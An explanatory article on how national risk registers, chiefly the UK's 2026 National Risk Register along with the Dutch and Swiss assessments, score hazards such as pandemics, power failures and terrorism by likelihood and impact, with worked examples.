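# National risk registers: how governments compare hazards by likelihood and impact

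## What is a national risk register, and what is it for?

A national risk register is a government's published comparison of the emergencies its country may face. Officials compare very different events, such as a pandemic, a power failure and a terrorist attack, and usually plot them on a risk matrix, a grid with a likelihood score on one axis and an impact score on the other. The United Kingdom has published its National Risk Register (NRR) since 2008. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a short companion for new readers, gives the number of risks as 95, of which 87 stand alone and 8 are linked scenarios.

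Several other governments make similar comparisons. The British process is comparatively easy to study because the public inquiry into Covid-19 released many of the government's working papers on it.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a source of harm that nobody intends, such as river flooding, while a threat is deliberate, such as a cyber attack on a water company. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023 edition* (2023) calls these "non-malicious" and "malicious" risks, the terms that official documents mostly use.

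Likelihood is the chance that a particular scenario happens at least once within the assessment period. This period is five years for non-malicious risks and two for malicious ones, because attackers' plans and abilities can change quickly. In 2025, for example, the government put the likelihood of severe space weather (eruptions on the sun that can disrupt flights, satellites and power supplies) at 5–25% within five years, according to the National Audit Office.

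Impact is the scale of the harm the scenario would cause. Assessors look at seven kinds of harm, from deaths and injuries to damage to the UK's relations abroad. In 2026 they raised the failure of drinking water supplies to the highest impact score, after further analysis pointed to much larger effects on essential services than they had expected.

Assessors can only score a hazard's likelihood and impact once they have specified which flood or pandemic they mean. The UK uses a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after assessors have excluded highly unlikely variations. In its 2026 guide, the UK government describes a river flood that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and knocks out services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The likelihood score applies to that scenario, not to flooding in general, which is far more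 likely.

The last pair of terms is acute and chronic. An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a major fire. A chronic risk is a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The usual example is antimicrobial resistance, in which germs evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. The NRR now covers only acute risks, while the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic ones.

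The line between events and slow trends is partly a matter of administrative convenience. In HM Government's *National Risk Register 2020 edition* (2020), antimicrobial resistance had its own place on the matrix, a few entries away from pandemics. Officials at the time scored such trends like events by writing the scenario as an increase in the problem over a set period.

### Two layers, and the people behind them

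Behind the public register stands a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The NRR is the version of it for outsiders.

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments of the British government, runs the process for both. It sets the method and converts the answers into scores, but other departments own most of the risks, under what Whitehall calls the lead government department model. The Cabinet Office official Roger Hargreaves (2023), in his *Supplementary Corporate Witness Statement* to the Covid-19 inquiry, traced the model to the principle that ministers answer to Parliament for their own fields. The Home Secretary announced the first list of lead departments in July 2002. The health department leads on pandemic influenza. The environment department leads the response to serious floods, then hands the recovery to the department for local government.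 The current list, the Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011), is a live document, last updated on 26 November 2026.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released a method paper that describes how the UK government assesses each risk. The department responsible for a risk drafts the reasonable worst-case scenario, with help from its chief scientific adviser, the intelligence agencies, industry and academics. It then enters likelihood and impact data in a spreadsheet supplied by the Cabinet Office. Groups of outside and government experts review the risks that cut across departments, and the Cabinet Office can dispute a score. The department that would have to manage an emergency therefore also makes the first estimate of how bad it would be, so the final assessment depends a lot on how strongly reviewers challenge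 that estimate.

The finished NSRA goes to departments, the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and local resilience forums, which are partnerships of the emergency services, councils and health bodies in one area. England has 38 forums and Wales has 4, while Scotland and Northern Ireland have equivalents. Each forum writes its own community risk register, starting from the national assessment. According to the 2026 guide, every local register in England gives high priority to flooding, water and power cuts, pandemics, terrorism and severe weather. The differences between registers come from geography. Local concerns include fuel deliveries to remote villages in Cumbria, surges from the North Sea in Lincolnshire, and, because of its technology sector, the cybersecurity of local services in Gloucestershire.

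Businesses and charities mostly have to work from the public version. For some years the government also gave firms a shorter document, the Business Resilience Planning Assumptions. Hargreaves explained that it set out the consequences many emergencies share, and that officials could publish it without harming national security because it gave no likelihoods and left out deliberate attacks.

The 2020 edition of the UK's register included preparedness advice for households. The UK government intended the 2023 edition for emergency planners, businesses (including small ones), voluntary organisations, and academics who might challenge the assessments. It stated that the register was not aimed at the general public, and directed people to separate campaigns and guidance.

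The amount of the NSRA that these readers can see has changed a good deal. In 2020, officials merged the classified entries into 38 broad categories and plotted each category at the average position of its risks. They did this partly for ease of use and partly because some entries were sensitive, but an average can hide a rare catastrophe among milder events. The 2023 edition was the first to follow the structure and content of the NSRA itself, and the government promised to withhold information only for specific reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality. In the 2026 guide, the government acknowledges that it still does not publish or individually list certain highly sensitive areas, particularly around conflict.

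### From the 2004 Act to the 2026 edition

The modern system starts with the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act defines an emergency, roughly, as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or the security of the UK. It also requires the main local responders, including councils and the emergency services, to assess from time to time the risk of an emergency in which they would have to act. The London Borough of Hillingdon's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register* cites this duty as the reason it exists.

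A classified National Risk Assessment (NRA) followed, covering civil emergencies inside the UK. At first, officials wanted a representative range of bad scenarios from which they could work out what responders might have to cope with, and they cared less about each individual risk. The first public register appeared in August 2008. Its full title referred to "civil emergencies", a term still used in the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies 2017 edition* (2017).

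In 2010 a new government commissioned the first NSRA because it wanted a broader assessment for its National Security Strategy. According to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*, the NSRA built on the NRA, extended its horizon to 20 years and included events overseas. Ministers then sorted the most important risks into three tiers. The two assessments ran in parallel for nearly a decade. Accounts of what each covered differ slightly. According to the fact sheet, the NSRA covered all national security risks, whereas Hargreaves remembers it as covering overseas risks with consequences for British interests.

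The Cabinet Office merged the assessments in its *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019). The stated aim was to let officials compare malicious with non-malicious risks, and domestic with international ones, directly in a single framework. The reasoning was that dangers cross borders and contribute to one another. However, the combined assessment covered only the next two years, whereas the older NSRA had covered risks 5 and 20 years ahead.

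Ten editions of the public register have appeared at irregular intervals, and the recent ones have changed the most. The government reviewed its method before the 2023 edition, with outside criticism from the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* and a House of Lords inquiry. It then removed chronic risks and lengthened the assessment window for non-malicious risks to five years. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) introduced a rolling process, in which departments reassess risks more often instead of waiting for one large periodic exercise. The 2026 edition added seven risks, according to Defence Online (2026), including interference in the democratic process and cyber attacks on police systems.

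### What the register claims to be

In edition after edition the government has attached the same two disclaimers. The scenarios are not predictions, and the list is not complete.

The incompleteness is deliberate. In the method paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released, officials call the NSRA "pragmatically selective" and list the tests a scenario must pass to be included. It must meet the 2004 Act's definition of an emergency or otherwise pose a serious threat to national security. It must have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year or, for an attack, be supported by credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the UK is vulnerable. It must also do enough damage to challenge central government.

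Even a scenario that passes all of this can be left out of the register. Officials try to avoid listing several risks with nearly identical consequences, so they may omit one if a likelier risk already represents it. They may also move a risk to a list of "risks under review" if they have too little evidence to assess it. A risk's absence from the register is therefore weak evidence of how seriously the government takes it. In 2020, HM Government left Covid-19 off the matrix because it was already happening, and covered it in a case study instead.

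This selectiveness makes sense because planners need the list to cover the range of consequences, not every cause. Heavy snow, a solar storm and a cyber attack on the grid are very different events, but each can leave people without electricity. A hospital that knows how long a bad power cut might last can buy the right generator and fuel without knowing which of the three will happen. The government therefore uses the NSRA to produce a set of planning assumptions, with figures for the number of casualties or the extent and duration of a power failure, for example, and builds general capabilities to match.

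### Why put unlike hazards on one scale?

It is not obvious that a government should compare floods with terrorist attacks, because their causes differ and so does the evidence. Flood assessments draw on decades of river measurements, while terrorism assessments rely on judgements about the intentions of hostile people. For a time, the government limited such comparisons. In the 2015 NSRA, officials assessed threats and hazards separately and brought them together only in the final conclusions about priorities.

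A common scale is useful because each department can rank its own risks, but none can judge whether flood defences or protection against cyber attacks should get more money. Central government has to make that choice, and will make it by default if it doesn't make it openly. According to Hargreaves, the original purpose of the NSRA in 2010 was to let the National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers, judge the relative importance of different risks and the capabilities needed to deal with them.

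A shared method also makes comparisons fairer. If the health department described a mild outbreak while the transport department described the worst crash it could imagine, the comparison would reflect the temperament of the people who wrote the scenarios. To prevent this, every department must describe a reasonable worst case, although deciding what is reasonable still takes judgement.

More practically, a register helps planners decide which emergencies need their own plans. General plans are enough for most emergencies, but pandemic influenza was long one of the few exceptions. The method paper divides the matrix into coloured zones for this purpose. A risk in the red zone probably needs specific planning, while responders can handle the consequences of many others through generic arrangements.

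Some of these uses need more precise scores than others. Rough magnitudes are enough to separate risks that have their own plan from those that don't. Officials took that view in 2012, when they stopped showing exact positions inside the squares of the NSRA's matrix because they considered such precision misleading. Deciding which of two risks comes first is harder, and official advice on whether to use the matrix that way has been inconsistent. In the foreword to the 2019 assessment, the deputy national security adviser and the government's chief scientific adviser asked readers to concentrate on the planning that follows from the risks "rather than where specific risks fall on the matrix". The 2026 guide, by contrast, presents the standard scales as a way for practitioners and businesses to compare threats accurately and prioritise their actions, and opens with a list of the most significant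 risks by likelihood and impact.

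## How does the UK score a hazard and place it in the matrix?

The UK places a risk on its matrix in six steps. Officials identify the risk, and the department responsible for it writes a scenario, estimates how likely that scenario is, and estimates how much harm it would do. Experts then challenge the assessment, and the Cabinet Office plots the result. Most of the arithmetic is public. The main exception is the rule for combining seven impact scores into one, although the published scores narrow down what that rule can be.

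### Choosing the risk and writing the scenario

Officials consult other departments, the devolved governments, government scientists, universities and industry to find hazards to assess, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition*. The lead department then turns a general concern such as flooding into a specific event.

Under internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the scenario should be a "challenging yet plausible" event based on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. A scenario may be set in London, but the same event could happen in another city or in Wales with a different likelihood and impact, so the national score is only a starting point for local planners.

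The choice of scenario affects both scores. If a department chooses a larger flood, the impact score rises but the likelihood score falls, because larger floods are rarer, so the point moves up and to the left on the matrix. Two departments could both follow the guidance and still place their hazards in different cells only because they chose scenarios of different severity.

Officials write several scenarios for a hazard when different versions of it would have substantially different impacts or need significantly different planning. For this reason, flooding has separate coastal, river and surface-water entries, and power failure has a national and a regional one.

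### Scoring likelihood

For accidents, natural events and disease, the department uses data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the percentage chance that its scenario will happen at least once in five years. That percentage falls into one of five bands.

These bands have two sets of labels. One comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) yardstick, which ties standard phrases such as "unlikely" to percentage ranges. The other appears in the Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), a local matrix with the same five bands.

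| Score | Chance within the assessment period | PHIA yardstick, as printed in the 2025 register | Staffordshire's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Remote chance (0–5%) | Very low |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance (0–5%) | Low |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance (0–5%) | Medium |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely (5–25%) | High |
| 5 | Over 25% | Anything from unlikely (25–35%) to almost certain (95–100%) | Very high |

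From the third band upwards, each likelihood band starts at five times the previous band's starting point. Equal steps of 20 percentage points would put almost every entry in the first column, because a reasonable worst case is by design a rare event. The government gives the same reason for starting the top band as low as 25%. As a result, a 30% chance and a 90% chance get the same score.

The two sets of labels differ most in the fourth band. In the 2026 guide, the UK government gives a future pandemic a likelihood of "5–25% (4) (High)". In the full 2026 register, published the same day, it still labels that band "highly unlikely", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Both labels are defensible, because a 5–25% chance is high for a list of rare disasters but in everyday terms means the event will probably not happen.

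The labels can easily mislead a reader who sees only one of them, so the percentage is safer to quote. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article for business continuity professionals, describes pandemics and water failure as having "a high likelihood of occurring", but the government estimates the chance of each scenario within five years at 25% or less.

Attacks need a different approach, because past frequency is a poor guide to what a hostile group will do next. Analysts instead assess whether anyone intends to carry out the attack, whether they have the capability, and how vulnerable the target is. For a cyber attack on a water company, analysts would ask whether any state or criminal group wants to cut off a city's water, whether it has software that can take over the equipment running the pumps and treatment works, and whether that equipment is open to attack from outside.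 Even a group with strong intent poses little immediate danger if it has no usable tools or the target is well protected.

Officials then combine the three judgements into a single percentage for the next two years, using the yardstick to help translate intelligence language into numbers. The 2025 register doesn't give the weight of each judgement. Its method chapter calls the score "comparable" with those for floods and accidents. All are percentages on the same five-point scale, but some may come from decades of measurements and others from an analyst's reading of someone's intentions. The scores also cover different time windows, which makes them harder to compare.

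### Scoring impact

The department next scores its scenario from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm:

- Human welfare covers deaths directly attributable to the event, casualties (including illness and mental health effects), and the need for evacuation and shelter.
- Behavioural impact means changes in what people do, or public outrage.
- Essential services range from transport, water and energy to schools, banks and government offices.
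- Economic damage includes working hours lost.
- Environmental impact is damage to the natural environment.
- Security covers the strain on police, armed forces, borders and the criminal justice system.
- International impact includes harm to the UK's relations abroad, breaches of international law, and displacement of people.

Departments also collect information on which vulnerable groups would suffer most, but this is descriptive and sits beside the seven scores.

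The government has published example thresholds for three of the measures. These come from the 2025 edition, with the names of the levels from its matrix:

| Measure | 1 (minor) | 2 (limited) | 3 (moderate) | 4 (significant) | 5 (catastrophic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1–8 | 9–40 | 41–200 | 201–1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Casualties | 1–18 | 17–80 | 81–400 | 400–2,000 | Over 2,000 |
| Economic cost | Millions of pounds | Tens of millions | Hundreds of millions | Billions | Tens of billions |

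The first two casualty bands overlap as printed. The first should presumably end at 16, to fit the pattern of the others. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the 2026 register gives the same upper limits for a "moderate" risk (200 deaths, 400 casualties and hundreds of millions of pounds), so the thresholds seem unchanged.

Like the likelihood scale, the impact scale is logarithmic, but its steps differ between measures. Each level multiplies deaths by about five and money by ten. If a given score means the same amount of harm on every measure, the table implies an exchange rate between lives and money, and that rate rises with the level. It is £1 million per death at the bottom of level 1, about £2.4 million at the bottom of level 3 (41 deaths and £100 million), and about £10 million at the bottom of level 5. This may just be a by-product of using round numbers, and it hardly matters for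 planning, but it means that a score of 4 for cost and a score of 4 for deaths are equivalent only by convention.

The assessment also concentrates on harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad. This helps to explain why the 2026 matrix places "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" one row below the loss of drinking water. The nuclear event could kill far more people, but most of them would be outside the UK.

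### How seven scores become one

The matrix uses one impact score for each hazard, so officials have to reduce the seven dimension scores to one. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains only that the scores "are then combined to provide a single overall impact score". The 2025 edition repeats this sentence word for word, and neither edition gives a formula. The 2026 guide instead describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions.

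That sounds like a rule that gives the most weight to the worst dimension. It could be a new rule, or a clearer description of the old one.

The published scores point towards the second. If officials took a plain average of the seven scores and rounded it to the nearest whole number, a risk would need at least 32 of the 35 available points for an overall 5, since 32 divided by 7 is 4.6 and 31 divided by 7 is 4.4. A pandemic does little direct damage to the environment. If it scored 1 there and 5 on the other six, it would have 31 points and an overall score of 4, but it was already a 5 in the 2025 edition. A national power failure was also a 5, and it is hard to see how a blackout could score close to the maximum for harm to international relations as well as for everything else.

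So the UK probably did not use a plain average in 2025 either. "Combined" may well have always meant a method that gives more weight to the highest scores, such as a weighted average or taking only the worst dimension. There is therefore no good evidence that the method changed between editions, and the exact formula remains unclear.

Two risks in the same row may have very little in common, because one can be placed there for its deaths and the other for its cost or disruption. The thresholds for a row are therefore not a forecast for every risk in it. For example, Infosecurity Magazine reported that some of the new cyber scenarios "could theoretically result in mass casualties", and listed up to 200 deaths for an attack on data centres. That figure is the ceiling of the "moderate" band for deaths, but the scenario might have received its score mainly for economic damage, with few deaths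 or none.

### Expert challenge and plotting

Before a risk goes into the matrix, reviewers check the department's submission. They correct or add to the evidence, point out where it is uncertain, and resolve inconsistencies in the impact scores. For the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office organised some review groups by type of risk, such as cyber attacks, and others by type of impact, such as damage to essential services. Each department mostly sees its own risks, but a group that reviews essential services across the whole assessment can notice if one department has scored a three-day loss of power as severe and another has scored it as minor. A further group considered which people each scenario would hit hardest.

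The chairs of the expert panels are now independent, according to the Cabinet Office's July 2026 progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*. This should make it easier for a panel to tell a department that it is wrong, but it doesn't settle who makes the final decision when they disagree.

Each score also gets a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that might change the score. On the page for an individual risk, lines extend from the plotted dot to show the range, which can be very wide. For "digital resilience failure", a new entry in 2026 that describes a mass IT outage, Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood between 1% and more than 25% and an impact between moderate and catastrophic, which covers nine of the 25 cells on the grid. The summary matrix leaves out this range and shows the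 risk as one number in one cell (significant impact, 5–25% likelihood).

Officials still plot some of the most sensitive risks as groups, at an average position, as they did throughout the 2020 edition, so the summary matrix also hides differences between the risks in a group. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noticed this in the 2023 register. Cyber attacks on different infrastructure sectors all shared one "moderate" position, even though one of them could bring down the national electricity grid, and a total grid failure had its own entry in the "catastrophic" row.

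### Three entries worked through

The pandemic entry, for example, covers a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen, which the World Health Organization calls "disease X". Before 2023, officials planned for an influenza-like illness. They now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread, and in the 2026 scenario, up to 50% of the population develops symptoms. The government acknowledges that the real share could be higher or lower. It expects health and social care services to face much higher demand for several years.

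The UK has roughly 69 million people, so the scenario implies up to about 34 million ill. Illness counts as a casualty, and that maximum is about 17,000 times the 2,000 casualties at which the top band starts. Deaths would also reach the top band, by exceeding 1,000, if three in every 100,000 people with symptoms died. The human welfare score is therefore 5 on any reasonable assumption, and because the most severe consequences drive the overall impact score, that is 5 as well. The likelihood estimate of 5–25% over five years scores 4, so the pandemic goes in the top row, in the second column from the right.

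The impact score barely depends on its main assumption, the share of people who fall ill. If only 5% fell ill, there would still be more than three million casualties and the score would be the same. Assuming 50% rather than 30% greatly changes how many hospital beds planners think they need, but not the cell in the matrix. For more detail, planners can turn to the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), which compares a selection of health risks over the same five years.

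A national power outage is also in the top row, but its harm begins with the loss of essential services rather than with illness, as in a pandemic. In this scenario the whole transmission system fails, and everyone without a backup generator loses power at once and without warning. Water and sewage, fuel distribution and communications quickly fail too. In the guide the government calls it a "low likelihood but catastrophic level risk". The matrix places it to the left of the pandemic because it is less likely, with a chance below 5% in five years. The 2026 edition includes lessons from the 2025 outages across Spain and Portugal.

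Terrorist attacks in publicly accessible places, by contrast, have the highest likelihood score but a lower impact. The matrix puts the chance of an attack above 25% over only two years. The impact rating rose from moderate in 2025 to significant in 2026, a level that corresponds to 201–1,000 deaths if deaths determine the rating. The guide attributes changes in the assessments of several terrorist and state threats to better evidence on likelihood and impact, but gives no details for this one.

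The number for terrorism makes more sense as a score for a reasonable worst case. The guide's examples of past incidents include the London Bridge attack of 2017, in which the attackers killed eight people. On the deaths scale alone, that attack would score 1. The 2025 register describes bombings and marauding attacks (in which attackers move through a place looking for victims) on separate pages, but the matrix combines them into one point.

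### What the 2026 matrix contains

The government added seven risks to the 89 in the 2025 edition and removed one, leaving 95 in the 2026 edition. It removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies to Europe, which reflects the UK's reduced reliance on Russian gas, according to the Cabinet Office's press release for the new edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). A general failure of gas supply remains on the matrix, with significant impact and a likelihood of 1–5%.

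Most of the additions concern digital systems. The entry for digital resilience failure draws on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company disabled computers around the world. Two entries cover data infrastructure, one for a cyber attack and one for other disruption, and others cover cyber attacks on water infrastructure and on police systems. The rest are interference in the democratic process, a severe disruption of criminal justice, and accidents that damage the country's main gas pipelines. This list has eight names, but only seven risks were added. The guide and the press release each give only part of the list, so two of the names may refer to the same entry, or one may be an older risk in a new form.

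The guide's matrix has 73 points, fewer than the number of risks because the guide groups some of them. The points are numbered 1 to 65, and some numbers are split by letter, such as 53a, 53b and 53c for the three kinds of flood, which adds eight more points. These eight are probably the "linked scenarios" that the government counts separately from the 87 standalone risks.

The matrix has six points in the catastrophic row, 20 in significant, 29 in moderate, 16 in limited and two in minor. The middle of the grid is crowded, partly because the register excludes risks with trivial consequences. The catastrophic row contains the pandemic, water failure, the national power outage, the largest chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and two radiation accidents, one at a British nuclear site and one overseas.

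Water failure has moved furthest in the matrix. In January 2025 it was in the bottom row as a minor risk with a likelihood below 5%. Eighteen months later it is in the same cell as the pandemic. Its impact rating rose because of the new analysis of essential services. Hospitals, schools and care homes would struggle to function, and an outage that lasted weeks or affected hundreds of thousands of customers could overwhelm the standard response. The guide doesn't explain why the likelihood also rose.

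A change in British water pipes over a year and a half is unlikely to explain a move from the lowest impact score to the highest. Either the earlier assessment missed something large, or the department wrote a much harsher scenario. The old score had been through the full procedure, which is a reason to treat any position on the matrix as provisional, especially if the risk has not been reviewed recently.

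The weather entries also show how much a score depends on the scenario, since each score refers to one severe scenario. Low temperatures and snow have a likelihood of 5–25%, while high temperatures and heatwaves have a likelihood of 1–5%. Both have an impact rated as significant. The heatwave that officials chose may be more extreme, relative to the UK's normal weather, than the cold spell. That could explain why it is rated less likely even though the UK broke temperature records in both May and June 2026.

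The guide also lists the risks the government considers most serious, and gives likelihood and impact as the criteria. The list doesn't follow directly from the matrix. Its broad heading on terrorist and state threats includes smaller-scale chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which are in the "limited" row of the matrix. The list leaves out both radiation accidents in the catastrophic row, presumably because they are so unlikely. Officials evidently used some further judgement to choose the list, and the guide gives no rule for it.

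## How do other governments compare hazards?

Most national risk assessments share the core of the British method, which is to score scenarios for likelihood and impact. Governments differ in who does the scoring, how they combine different kinds of harm, and whether they put terrorist attacks on the same chart as floods. These choices can greatly change a hazard's ranking. The Swiss borrowed from the British and the Dutch, so agreement between these countries is weaker evidence than it would be if each had developed its method independently.

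### The Netherlands: six interests and a weighted sum

In 2007 the Dutch government approved a security strategy that relied on multi-criteria analysis, a way of comparing things on several criteria at once. Analysts score each thing on every criterion, weight the criteria, and add up the weighted scores. *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands* (Wijnmalen and Pruyt, 2009) sets out the method.

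The current full Dutch assessment is the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), a government-wide analysis by the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of research bodies. The country's security strategy for 2023–2029 is based on it, and the government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* confirmed in June 2026 that both still apply.

The network has seven core members. Five are institutes for public health, applied science, international relations, economics and justice research, and two are the civilian and military intelligence services. In Britain, departments score their own risks first, which creates a conflict of interest. The Dutch arrangement mostly avoids this, although the intelligence services still help to judge threats they also work on.

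The analysts started from six national interests: territorial security, physical security, economic security, ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. They treat a threat as a national security matter if it could seriously damage at least one of these interests. They wrote more than 60 scenarios under nine themes, such as infectious diseases, cyber threats and interference in democracy. In January and February 2022, experts scored each scenario on two five-level scales, with likelihood running from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and impact from "limited" to "catastrophic".

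The Dutch method adds up the weighted scores to get one impact score, but the value of each impact class rises steeply with severity. For example, if all six interests have equal weight and the five classes are worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 points, a scenario that is catastrophic for one interest and harmless to the rest gets 81 points, while one that does third-class ("serious") damage to all six gets 54. If the classes were worth 1 to 5 points instead, the first scenario would get 5 and the second 18, so the second would rank higher. With steep values, a weighted sum works much like the British approach, in which the most severe consequences drive the score.

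The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid did not settle on one ranking. It looked at the results in three ways:

- By likelihood, the scenarios at the top include wildfires, an influenza epidemic, hybrid operations by other states (which mix tools such as disinformation and cyber attacks), and collateral damage from cyber attacks aimed elsewhere.
- By impact, the worst are a flood from the sea and a new pandemic comparable to Covid-19. Each would do catastrophic damage to several interests.
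- By both together, the top nine are heat and drought, hurricanes in the Caribbean part of the kingdom, wildfires, an influenza epidemic, a pandemic, disrupted trade, problems with fossil fuel imports, Russian hybrid operations, and an attack on a cloud provider.

The sea flood has one of the two highest impacts but is missing from the combined list, presumably because Dutch sea defences make it unlikely. A reader who saw only the combined list might conclude that flood defence had become a lower priority, even though the low likelihood depends on maintaining those defences. The analysts therefore suggest a different use for each list. For likely events, the government should check that society can cope. For the worst events, it should try to keep the likelihood as low as possible, while asking whether further spending is worth the extra safety. The combined list can help to set priorities,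 but the analysts say that choosing among the three lists is outside their remit.

The risks have also changed since 2022. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine after the expert sessions had ended, although one scenario already described the temporary occupation of an EU member state. According to *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2024), the regional safety authority Veiligheidsregio Brabant-Noord's summary of a later national review, the risk from most threats has grown.

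### Is the Dutch method sound?

In *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, Vlek (2013) examined an earlier version of the method using decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Vlek reviewed every stage, from writing scenarios to deciding what capabilities the country needs, and found the method thorough but flawed.

Some criticisms concern the inputs. Too few stakeholders had a say, which is a problem because the weights express how much people care about different harms. Some scenarios might be false alarms, because a detailed story can make an event seem more credible than it is. The likelihood estimates came from a mixture of methods. Vlek also thought the scheme for scoring impact was too rigid.

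Other criticisms are that the method only partly applied its own definition of risk as probability times effect, forced very different scenarios into one comparison, and had no clear rule for deciding when a risk was acceptable or when the government should do more about it. Vlek did not think these weaknesses were unique to the Dutch method.

Mixing methods for estimating likelihood is hard to avoid when the evidence on floods and attacks is so different. The lack of a decision rule is a more serious problem, and the 2022 assessment still doesn't include one. Analysts have good reason to leave value judgements to ministers, but ministers then receive three different lists with no rule for choosing between them.

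### Switzerland: putting a price on every harm

The Swiss government publishes much more of its risk calculations than the British government does. Its analysis covers 44 hazards, and the method is in the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National risk analysis methodology* (2026).

For each hazard, officials outline a significant, a major and an extreme scenario. For earthquakes, these have magnitudes of about 5.5, 6.5 and 7.0. Experts score only the major scenario, which must be serious but still plausible. It serves the same purpose as the British reasonable worst case and has the same weakness: someone has to decide which pandemic is as "major" as which earthquake. The office acknowledges that this leaves some leeway.

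About 265 experts took part in the latest edition, 68% from the public sector, 26% from the private sector and 6% from academia. They worked in groups of 6 to 25 and mostly used the Delphi method, in which each expert writes down an estimate before hearing anyone else's. Those with the lowest and highest figures explain their reasoning, and everyone can then revise. If the group still can't agree, it uses the average or the median.

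Further workshops then compared the results across hazards, and experts could move a score by only one step up or down. The rule prevents large changes without good evidence, but would also slow the correction of a large mistake. Water failure moved by more than one step in the latest British register, which no Swiss hazard could do in one of these workshops.

The experts estimate 12 types of damage to people, the environment, the economy and society. Officials then convert each type into Swiss francs, using roughly what society would pay to avoid one unit of it. These are some of the prices:

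| Harm | Price (CHF) |
|---|---|
| One death | 7.4 million |
| One life-threatening injury or illness | 500,000 |
| One square kilometre of damaged ecosystem, for a year | 330,000 |
| One person without an essential good or service, for a day | 500 |
| One person in need of assistance, for a day | 250 |

Four types of damage have no natural unit: violations of Swiss territory, damage to cultural heritage, damage to the country's reputation, and loss of public confidence in government. Experts assign each to one of up to eight classes, and each class has a fixed monetary value. For example, a lasting or irreversible loss of confidence is valued at CHF 87 billion.

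Because every harm is measured in francs, officials can add them together. The exchange rate between lives and money is also explicit. One death equals CHF 5 million in every damage class, and officials add the other CHF 2.4 million later to cover lost work and spending. The British thresholds also imply a rate, but it rises about tenfold from the bottom of the scale to the top.

### A pandemic in francs

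The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Pandemie* (2026) describes a new airborne virus that reaches Switzerland within about four weeks of its discovery. The first wave infects 2.3 million people, a quarter of the population. The pandemic lasts about a year, and vaccination starts after six months.

Over the whole period, about 15,000 people die. Another 11,000 become critically ill, 90,000 become seriously ill, and about 5 million have a mild illness. The method counts a serious case as 0.1 of a life-threatening one and a mild case as 0.003. The total is 11,000 + 9,000 + 15,000, or 35,000 weighted cases of illness.

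Medicines, masks, tests and other medical products also run short. About 5 million people wait an average of five weeks for them, which makes 175 million person-days. Medical products count as essential, so each person-day has the full value of CHF 500.

Applying the published prices to the main items gives this result:

| Harm | Calculation | CHF billion |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 15,000 × 7.4 million | 111 |
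| Illness | 35,000 × 500,000 | 17.5 |
| Shortage of medical products | 175 million × 500 | 87.5 |
| Treatment, vaccines, tests and lost wages | Direct estimate | 26 |
| Lost economic output | Direct estimate | 20 |
| Total | | 262 |

This leaves out smaller items and the loss of public confidence, which could add tens of billions. The official total is CHF 100–300 billion.

The last step is to multiply the damage by its frequency. The Federal Office for Civil Protection estimates that this scenario happens about once in 30 years, with an expected loss of about CHF 8.8 billion a year. Dividing the main items' total of CHF 262 billion by 30 gives CHF 8.7 billion, so these items account for nearly all of the expected loss.

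Deaths make up only about 42% of the total. The shortage of medical products makes up a third, more than direct costs and lost output combined. That share depends on classifying medical products as "essential" rather than "very important". If they were classified as "very important", each day of shortage would count for a tenth as much, and the total would fall to about CHF 183 billion. The Federal Office for Civil Protection acknowledges that these weights for goods and services have no scientific basis and that it developed them through use.

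Some of the implied comparisons are odd. The method values the five-week wait for medical products at slightly more than the CHF 87 billion it assigns to the top class for violations of territory, a lasting occupation of a significant part of Switzerland. An occupation's total would be much higher because the method counts deaths and economic damage separately, but few people would rate the wait and the violation of territory as about equal.

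I think the method is still better for making this problem public. Any method that combines deaths with shortages uses an exchange rate between them, stated or not, and here a critic can find it, change it and see how the results change. The office itself recently raised the value of a death from CHF 6.2 million to 7.4 million, which by itself adds CHF 18 billion to the pandemic's estimated damage.

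The scenario's 15,000 deaths are also close to recent experience, as more than 14,000 people in Switzerland died with or from Covid-19. In the unscored extreme version, half the population catches the virus in the first wave and about 45,000 people die. The office leaves out extreme scenarios because it argues that they can strongly influence priorities without being of practical use to planners.

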